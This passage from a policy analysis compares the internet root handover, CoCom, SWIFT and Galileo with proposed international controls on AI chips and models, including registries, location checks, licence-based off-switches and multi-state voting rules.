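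A CoCom-style veto would have been hard to keep in a group that included Russia, since Russia could have blocked Western sales to its rivals. The group still needs consensus to change its control lists, and Russia's consent to new controls has been hard to get since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. Russia could not stop this, because each participating country acted under its own law.

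### Computer limits that could not keep up

American computer controls in the 1990s show how quickly a technical limit can become outdated. Until early 1994, the United States treated a computer that reached 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer and applied special safeguards to its export. It then raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS.

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system with four groups of countries. Civilian buyers in the group that included China and Russia could get computers below a certain speed without an individual licence:

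| Announcement | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary processors were improving fast, and manufacturers could put several in one machine. In 1999 Apple used the controls to advertise its Power Mac G4, showing the desktop computer surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also link many cheap computers together, so limiting each machine's speed did little to restrict their total computing power.

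AI chips are easier to control than those computers because far fewer companies can make them. But the limit for China has risen at a similar rate. In October 2022 the threshold was a total processing performance of 4,800, and by January 2026 BIS was willing to consider sales of chips up to 21,000, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Chips below the new ceiling still need a licence.

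### What Pax Silica's members may refuse one another

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the European Union as members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is not on the list. It attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

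Pax Silica has no equivalent of CoCom's veto. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the founding declaration non-binding and says the declaration introduced no new chip policies. In San Francisco on 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They called the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and planned working groups on matters such as supply chains and security. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", but set up no vote on exports and did not promise to supply one another.

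Members can therefore refuse one another anything their own laws allow them to refuse. Within two days after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, BIS released its rule requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for Singapore. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, but its trade minister used the same trip to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, the bill to restrict ASML's sales to China (IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026)).

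The United States has considered asking its partners not to join China's rival framework. In August Reuters obtained a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed a related statement on AI. According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), the letter would bar them from also joining the Chinese framework, as Kazakhstan had done. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change.

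### Knowing where the chips are

Proposals for international control of AI chips usually start with a registry. Every advanced chip would have an identifier, and its owners would report each sale and move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry as part of a system for stopping dangerous training runs.

A registry does not give anyone control over chips already in use, so to enforce it, manufacturers or their governments would have to withhold new chips from owners who could not account for their old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its tracking system on TSMC's dominance of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and notes that production could stop in the worst case. Under that plan, Taiwan and the United States would have far more power than the other participants, whatever the registry's voting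 rules.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that smuggled chips may have left no formal records. Governments might also hide chips in military data centres or stockpile them before an agreement took effect. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspections could start without new technology, by counting chips and installing cameras. But inspectors would need access to the buildings, so each host government could block inspections on its territory.

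Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key and using it on another device. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

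Companies have begun to use location checks. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have the Commerce Department require these checks on advanced chips within 180 days, before companies could export them (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). A House committee has passed the bill, but it is not yet law.

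Nvidia and BIS would be in charge of these checks, not an international body. A failed check could lead them to refuse the owner's next order, but the chip would keep working.

### Chips that need permission to run

An off-switch would let someone disable a chip after delivery. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, and whoever controls the system signs a licence for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks part of the chip's calculations, making the results useless. The design relies on licence renewals because nobody could reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection.

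The circuits would take up little space. Ansari says each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Work that began now would take effect between 2032 and 2034, when chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

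Whoever holds the signing key could shut down other countries' data centres, so few governments would accept the United States holding it alone. Researchers have suggested two ways to share this power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it. Any one state could then stop the run, just as any member of CoCom could block an exception. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a licence that any one of several major states could grant, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

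| Proposal | Who could refuse | What exists in December 2026 | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chipmakers and their governments, for future chips | Company records, customs data and methods of inspection | A shared international registry |
| Location checks | Nvidia and BIS, for future chips | Nvidia's tracking software | Hardware that resists tampering by a state |
| Off-switch | Whoever holds the signing key | Chips that check signed software when they start | An AI chip that stops without a licence |
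| Control by several states | One state or a group, depending on the voting rule | Methods for requiring several digital signatures | Any working version on AI chips |

States would also have to agree on the rules that the chips enforce. Aarne and Petrie suggest that all major participants should sign each new set of rules, which might expire after three months so that owners could not keep using an old version. But if negotiations failed, every chip could lock. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

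Letting a majority extend the old rules would reduce this danger, but two of three participants could then refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests varying the required majority by decision, with more signatures needed to replace the whole system than to adjust a number within an agreed range.

Governments would also have to trust the chips themselves. Rival blocs could each supply a security processor for each chip, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one in every thousand chips made, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip.

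Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The first bloc to break the agreement can expect:

W × (1 − d) × p

Here W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to break away would win if there were no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if p is above 74 per cent. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much a government values winning, which its rivals can only guess. Chips that enforce rules could also tempt a bloc to cheat, because the controls would still restrict its rival's chips after it had escaped them.

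### Five states and their mistakes

The voting rule also determines which mistakes matter most. Suppose five states vote on a training run that they should allow, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. The run has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of going ahead if all five must approve, and a 99.1 per cent chance if three approvals are enough.

Now suppose that the same states can order a shutdown, and each wrongly does so 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is 41 per cent if any one of them can act alone, and 0.9 per cent if three must agree.

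A three-of-five rule therefore looks much better in both cases. ICANN's Empowered Community, which also has five members, uses a similar rule for some of its decisions. But a government that thinks a single missed danger would be catastrophic might prefer to let any state order a shutdown. Large states also have a reason to reject majority voting. Aarne and Petrie point out that the other states could combine against them, for example by restricting a type of chip that mainly one country uses.

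### When allies vote together

The calculation assumes that each state decides independently, which is often unrealistic for allies. They may rely on the same intelligence, and a powerful ally can press the others to agree, as the United States did before the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. The MATCH Act would make such pressure part of American law by setting a deadline for allies to adopt American restrictions.

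Suppose three of the five states always vote together. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the three now make the same mistakes:

| Outcome | Five independent states | Three allies vote together |
|---|---|---|
| Valid request passes when all must approve | 59.0% | 72.9% |
| Valid request passes when three must approve | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| Wrongful shutdown when any one can act | 41.0% | 27.1% |
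| Wrongful shutdown when three must agree | 0.9% | 10.0% |

Under a three-of-five rule, the three allies decide every case, so the risk of a wrongful shutdown is the same as if one state had sole control. Unanimity works better than before, because only three independent opinions can go wrong.

Looser ties between states also raise the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If two allies each copy a leading state's vote half the time and otherwise decide independently, the probability under a three-of-five rule is 4.1 per cent, more than four times the figure for independent states.

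Designers could reduce this problem by requiring approval from at least two rival blocs, which are less likely to make the same mistake. But then either bloc could veto every request, as a single member could in CoCom.

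## How far the internet precedent applies to chips, clouds and models

American approval of root zone changes ended when a contract expired. Few of the refusals in AI supply have ended so cleanly:

| Who could refuse, and what | Instrument | Time to take effect | Appeal | Way around | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA: root zone changes, to 2016 | Contract with ICANN, agreement with Verisign | At once, by withholding approval | No published procedure | Rival root or older copy of the file | Contract expired |
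| Any CoCom member: sales to the Soviet bloc, to 1994 | Objection in committee | At once | Diplomacy | False descriptions; defying the committee | Members closed CoCom |
| Dutch government: ASML's EUV machine, 2019 | Lapsed export licence | On the expiry date | No formal refusal to contest | Repeated exposures on DUV machines | Still refused |
| Chinese government: Nexperia's chips, 2025 | Export controls | Weeks until carmakers cut output | Diplomacy | Factories elsewhere | Trade deal |
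| BIS: Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Notice to one company | At once | Licence application, lobbying | Smuggling, rented chips | Reversed in three months |
| Chinese government: H200 imports, 2026 | Customs, private guidance | Days or weeks | No published decision | Use outside the mainland | Rationing |
| BIS: chips for data centres serving China, 2026 | Interim final rule | 3 days for new sales, 90 for existing rentals | Licence application, public comment | Small contracts with unconnected operators | In force |
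| US Treasury: the ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Sanctions list | At most 14 weeks | Treasury or American courts | Swiss email provider | Court moved away from Microsoft |
| Microsoft: Nayara's email, 2025 | Its reading of EU sanctions | At most ten days | Delhi High Court | Indian email provider | Restored after lawsuit |
| Pentagon: Anthropic's models, 2026 | Designations under two laws | Up to 180 days | Two federal courts | Other suppliers | One blocked, one in force |
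| Commerce Department: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | Under five hours | No quick route to a court | Older or competing models | Lifted after 18 days |

Only NTIA and CoCom's members gave up their power to refuse. The others can refuse access again, even where they have restored it. That makes the root an attractive precedent for anyone who wants to limit American control over AI, but the root differs from AI supply in several ways that affect whether the same approach would work.

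### A single root and many models

The most obvious difference is that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root, as Chris McElroy noted in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Mark Datysgeld replied that the unique root made it possible to control the naming system in a way that is unlikely with AI. Everyone needs the same root, but anyone can copy a published model, retrain it and run the result.

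Customers who lose access to one AI model can usually move to another. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could turn to an older Claude model or to OpenAI within minutes. A country whose top-level domain was removed from the internet's root zone would have had no comparable alternative.

The internet precedent does not hold for lithography, although the internet's root file and EUV machines both gave somebody a lasting veto. The root file was easy to copy but hard to replace, because a replacement was useless until nearly everyone adopted it. A chipmaker could use a rival EUV machine without anyone else's agreement, but nobody has managed to build one. How long a veto lasts depends on how long a substitute takes, and uniqueness is only one reason for a long delay.

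AI chips fall somewhere in between. Datysgeld thought users could probably get around limits on computing supply, and noted that an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can run many existing open models. He is right about running small models, but H200 server prices in China tripled within a year, which suggests that the limits do constrain the training of large ones.

Governments also had a shared interest in keeping the internet's single root neutral, because they all depended on it. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, recalls in the CircleID article *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that anyone sane wants one AI. A government that fears losing access to American models can use Chinese ones or pay for its own, so it has less reason to spend years building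 a shared institution.

### Free entries and scarce chips

The managers of the internet's root mostly approve any request that meets their technical conditions, and giving .nz a new server takes nothing away from .fr. But a chip that goes to one customer is unavailable to the next, which is why BIS made H200 exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. A neutral chip authority would have to rank the buyers who met its technical conditions, and some would lose out even if nobody considered them an adversary.

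Internet bodies handle some scarce things, though. Only one registry can run .web, and a bidder paid $135 million for that right at an ICANN auction in 2016. The central pool of older-style internet addresses ran out in 2011, and such addresses now sell for tens of dollars each. The six million that AFRINIC tried to take back were probably worth more than $100 million, which helps explain why that quarrel paralysed the registry. This is only one case, but it suggests that a neutral body has a harder time when it controls something valuable that only one party can have.

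Open weights are more like entries in the DNS root zone, because one person's download doesn't reduce what is available to others. But running the model still requires chips, which are scarce.

### A contract that could lapse

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, unlike NTIA's contract. BIS can withdraw a rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it can also write another. One administration's promise not to do so would not bind the next.

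An expiry date might not have made much difference. The previous export control law lapsed in 1994 and, after a short revival, again in 2001. Congress did not replace it until 2018. Presidents kept the controls going by declaring national emergencies under the same sanctions law that Trump later used against the ICC. NTIA's approval ended in 2016 because the contract could lapse and the administration wanted it to.

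One advantage of a statute for the party refused access is that it sets limits a court can enforce. A federal judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, partly because the company was not an "adversary" under the law in question. Export law offers less of this protection and allows secrecy. The Commerce Department did not publish its June letter to Anthropic, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on press reports to infer which law the department used.

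The root still depends on private agreements. CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* objects that these contracts and memoranda have no basis in public international law. But contracts can make a supplier replaceable. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who helped design the 2016 arrangements, explain that Verisign had an eight-year agreement with ICANN, and that after three years the internet community could require ICANN to give the work to someone else. A similar clause in a chip contract would do little to make TSMC replaceable, because no other manufacturer could take over its most advanced work.

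### A veto in reserve

The United States benefited from its power to approve changes to the internet's root zone as long as it rarely refused them, because deleting a country's domain would have driven other countries towards a rival root. BIS, by contrast, intends to use export controls, because the threat of refusal alone would not keep chips from China.

Using them has a similar drawback, however. Mueller's Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech argues in *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) that each new restriction strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips. American officials can accept this drawback in China's case because they want it to have fewer advanced chips now. They have no comparable reason to deprive Germany or Japan, and a cut-off would give customers there a reason to leave American suppliers. For allies, then, American control over AI looks more like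 the old control over the root, in that it is most valuable if it isn't used.

The June order on Anthropic's models departed from this logic. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access days later. A European official could reasonably conclude that the United States is less careful with AI models than it was with the DNS root.

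The .xxx case suggested that an unused veto can still influence decisions, and the same is true of model releases. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's early look at new models as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the tests are classified and that developers cannot appeal. NTIA had no appeal procedure either, but it published the steps it followed.

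### Who would take over

By 2016 ICANN, Verisign and the root server operators were already doing all the necessary work on the root, so they could carry on without NTIA.

If the US government stopped licensing AI chips, Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies would decide who got them. They would presumably favour the customers who paid most or suited their plans. Some also compete with their own customers. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. A committee of such companies would struggle to judge one another's products fairly, and its members could break competition law if they jointly refused to supply a customer.

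But the internet's institutions were not ready at the start either. ICANN was new in 1998. In an interview published as *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller recalls that ICANN delayed board elections, isolated the critics who won seats and eventually abolished the elections. The US government made reform a condition of giving up its oversight of ICANN. The lack of a neutral AI body today therefore does not show that one is impossible.

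A better reason for doubt is the kind of work the body would do. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, points out in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that governments could leave the internet's daily operation to technical experts without much risk. He thinks AI needs firmer rules because its risks are political and its systems act with more autonomy. Deciding whether a model would help attackers takes judgement, and competent people disagreed about whether Fable 5 would.

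### Decades and months

ICANN planned to replace the main cryptographic key for the root on 11 October 2017. Computers use this key to check that root data is genuine. Measurements raised doubts that some networks were ready, so ICANN postponed the change by exactly a year. Drazek and colleagues count the delay as a success, and it probably was, since the old key still worked and a mistake could have cut users off.

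AI policy can change several times in a year. Nvidia's H20 chip went from legal to blocked and back to legal within three months in 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals in January 2026, when the government reopened H200 sales to China while Congress showed growing interest in restricting remote access.

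ICANN's procedures would be too slow to deal with controls like those on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. Its Empowered Community can take 49 days after the petition period ends to reject a budget.

This objection is weaker for the slow parts of the supply chain. The Dutch have refused the same type of machine for seven years, and a new chip factory takes years to build, so a body that deliberated for 49 days could still have a say over either. ICANN can also act quickly when it already has a rule, as it did when it answered Ukraine within two days. An AI body could act as quickly if its members had agreed on a rule in advance, but they would have to keep updating it, as BIS has done with its chip thresholds.

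### What the internet case can still teach

Mueller has done most to argue that the 2016 handover is relevant to later technologies. His book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, which Internet Governance Project's *New Book* (2025) summarises, argues that private governance protected the internet's registries from struggles between states. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, he cites ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domains and warns that states tend to turn technologies into weapons or tools of surveillance. He wants people to consider self-regulation and new transnational arrangements for AI before national controls. In August 2026 he went further and wrote that AI governance is "just like Internet governance", because both technologies belong to one digital system that crosses borders.

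The events of 2022 support him on registries, but they are weaker evidence about AI. ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request partly because nobody had ever made it responsible for punishing aggression. But many governments expect somebody to keep dangerous models from attackers and advanced chips from hostile armies, and a private body that refused to do this would probably soon lose its independence.

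In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller finds that current proposals to govern AI often are unworkable or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree. He does not propose an ICANN for chips, and he told Hendrix that he did not know where a better balance between markets and regulation would come from, since nation states, agreements among them and purely private bodies all seemed inadequate. His argument is more useful as a warning about creating new vetoes than as a guide to managing existing ones.

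The handover offers some evidence that a country can benefit from giving up a power. Brookings argued that leaving the root to ICANN had strengthened the American negotiating position, because the United States could oppose government control of the internet without looking hypocritical. The UN's 2025 review left ICANN alone, which is consistent with this argument, although governments might have done so anyway.

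The United States could try something similar with allies by promising not to cut off hosted models without giving notice and publishing its reasons. It would be difficult to make that promise believable. NTIA's promise became believable when ICANN and Verisign removed the approval step from their systems, so that a later official could not simply start refusing again. An equivalent for Claude might be a copy that a European company could run under agreed conditions. Anthropic would then have to trust that company to protect the weights, and the US government would have to license their export or promise not to block it.

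The internet case also shows that a government can put pressure on an organisation incorporated in its territory. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry for .org to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. The attorney general of California, where ICANN is incorporated, urged it to block the transfer, and ICANN's board did so in April 2020. Drazek and colleagues acknowledge that some people worried about political influence on the board. ICANN cannot easily leave California, because changing its articles requires approval from three-quarters of its directors and from the Empowered Community. Any new AI body would face similar pressure from its host. China wants to put its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where Chinese authorities could exert such pressure.

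The Treasury and the courts kept their power over ICANN after NTIA left, which is perhaps the most useful lesson of the internet precedent. The Treasury's sanctions also reached the ICC's prosecutor through Microsoft, with no export licence involved. An ally with a promise from BIS alone could therefore still lose its cloud services through sanctions, so it would need a commitment that covered both export controls and sanctions.

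### Proposals for an ICANN for AI

People who know ICANN well disagree about how much of it to copy. Esther Dyson, its founding chair, backs a plan that would use ICANN's own root. In *A critical and timely question*, she explains that the Agent Community Foundation wants to run a new domain, .agent, for AI agents that deal with the public. The agents' owners would have to meet transparency and liability requirements, and Dyson would also like them to carry insurance.

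Applications were due in August 2026, and Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. Applying costs at least $500,000, including legal fees. The foundation hopes to qualify as a community applicant, since it could not afford to outbid commercial applicants at auction. Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud support it, but when Dyson wrote, OpenAI and the other best-known developers had not signed on.

The registry could refuse or withdraw an agent's .agent address, but the agent could keep running and use another one. The plan could still work if customers came to distrust agents without a .agent address, much as they might distrust a university without a .edu site.

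Dyson says it is "complicated" whether ICANN itself should be the model. She values its infrastructure but considers it a laissez-faire regulator, and says its committee for individual users struggled to get them interested in domain names. AI might draw more public interest, but taking part would still require time and money, which companies can spare more easily than volunteers can.

Kleinwächter would apply to AI the internet governance principle that governments, companies, engineers and civil society decide together. He also wants openness and attention to AI's social effects as well as its technology. The US government opposes even a weaker form of global oversight. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI." A shared body could hardly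 control American chips or models while the US government objects.

Mok says ICANN cannot be a model for AI, although he would like AI governance to share power more widely. He also notes that recurring domain-name fees pay for ICANN and for public participation in it. An AI body would need another source of income, and if it relied on a few large companies or governments, they could threaten to stop paying.

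CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a reply to Mok, makes a different criticism of ICANN, that applicants have won cases in its independent review process without getting a real remedy. Its main example is DotConnectAfrica, which won a ruling against ICANN in 2015 but never got to run .africa. The article misreads Mok as recommending ICANN, but its complaint is relevant to anyone designing an appeals process, because a ruling does little for the winner if the body that lost can carry on much as before.

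Other proposals avoid a single centre. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposed bodies based on seven institutional models. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* prefers a network of organisations, so that the failure of one would not stop the others. A network suits research and standards better than export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that separate national export rules leave gaps for people to exploit.

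A new body could also try to create a chokepoint, for example by approving the software connections through which other companies use hosted models. American and Chinese law would have to require developers to take part, and users could still bypass the body by downloading open-weight models.

### SWIFT and Galileo

SWIFT is in one way a closer precedent than the root, because governments have repeatedly used it to cut banks off. It is a cooperative under Belgian law that connects more than 11,000 institutions. On 15 March 2012, Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect Iranian banks two days later under EU sanctions. SWIFT says it reconnected many of them in 2016 and suspended some Iranian banks again in November 2018, this time on its own assessment of financial stability. The United States was then restoring its sanctions on Iran, so American pressure probably mattered too. Russia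 had more time to prepare. It had built its own messaging system after 2014, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) reports that the first seven Russian banks had ten days between the EU's decision and their disconnection. Mesbah Sharaf and Abdelhalem Shahen, writing in Asia Times, call the Russian system a buffer that kept some payments moving but could not replace SWIFT's reach. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025) reports that messages from Russian users fell from 70 million in 2022 to 18 million in 2024, though Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work. The cut-off was also incomplete, as the European Commission later proposed removing about 60 more banks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*. A country without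 Nvidia's chips could similarly keep AI services running on domestic chips, but at a higher cost and with weaker models.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, shows what it takes to build a second supplier. The US military runs GPS and deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. Washington later ordered new satellites without that feature, but Europe still wanted a system under civilian control. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016, after about €10 billion of spending. The United States objected that Galileo's signals could interfere with a military GPS signal, and the two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Phones can therefore use both systems, and when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users relied on GPS. Europe could do something similar with AI by keeping its own chips and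 open models ready while it continues to buy American services. It would have to keep spending, because AI chips, unlike navigation signals, are mostly useless after ten years. Galileo also gave the EU the power to refuse access to others. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost access to the encrypted Galileo service for governments and armed forces, which British companies had helped to build.
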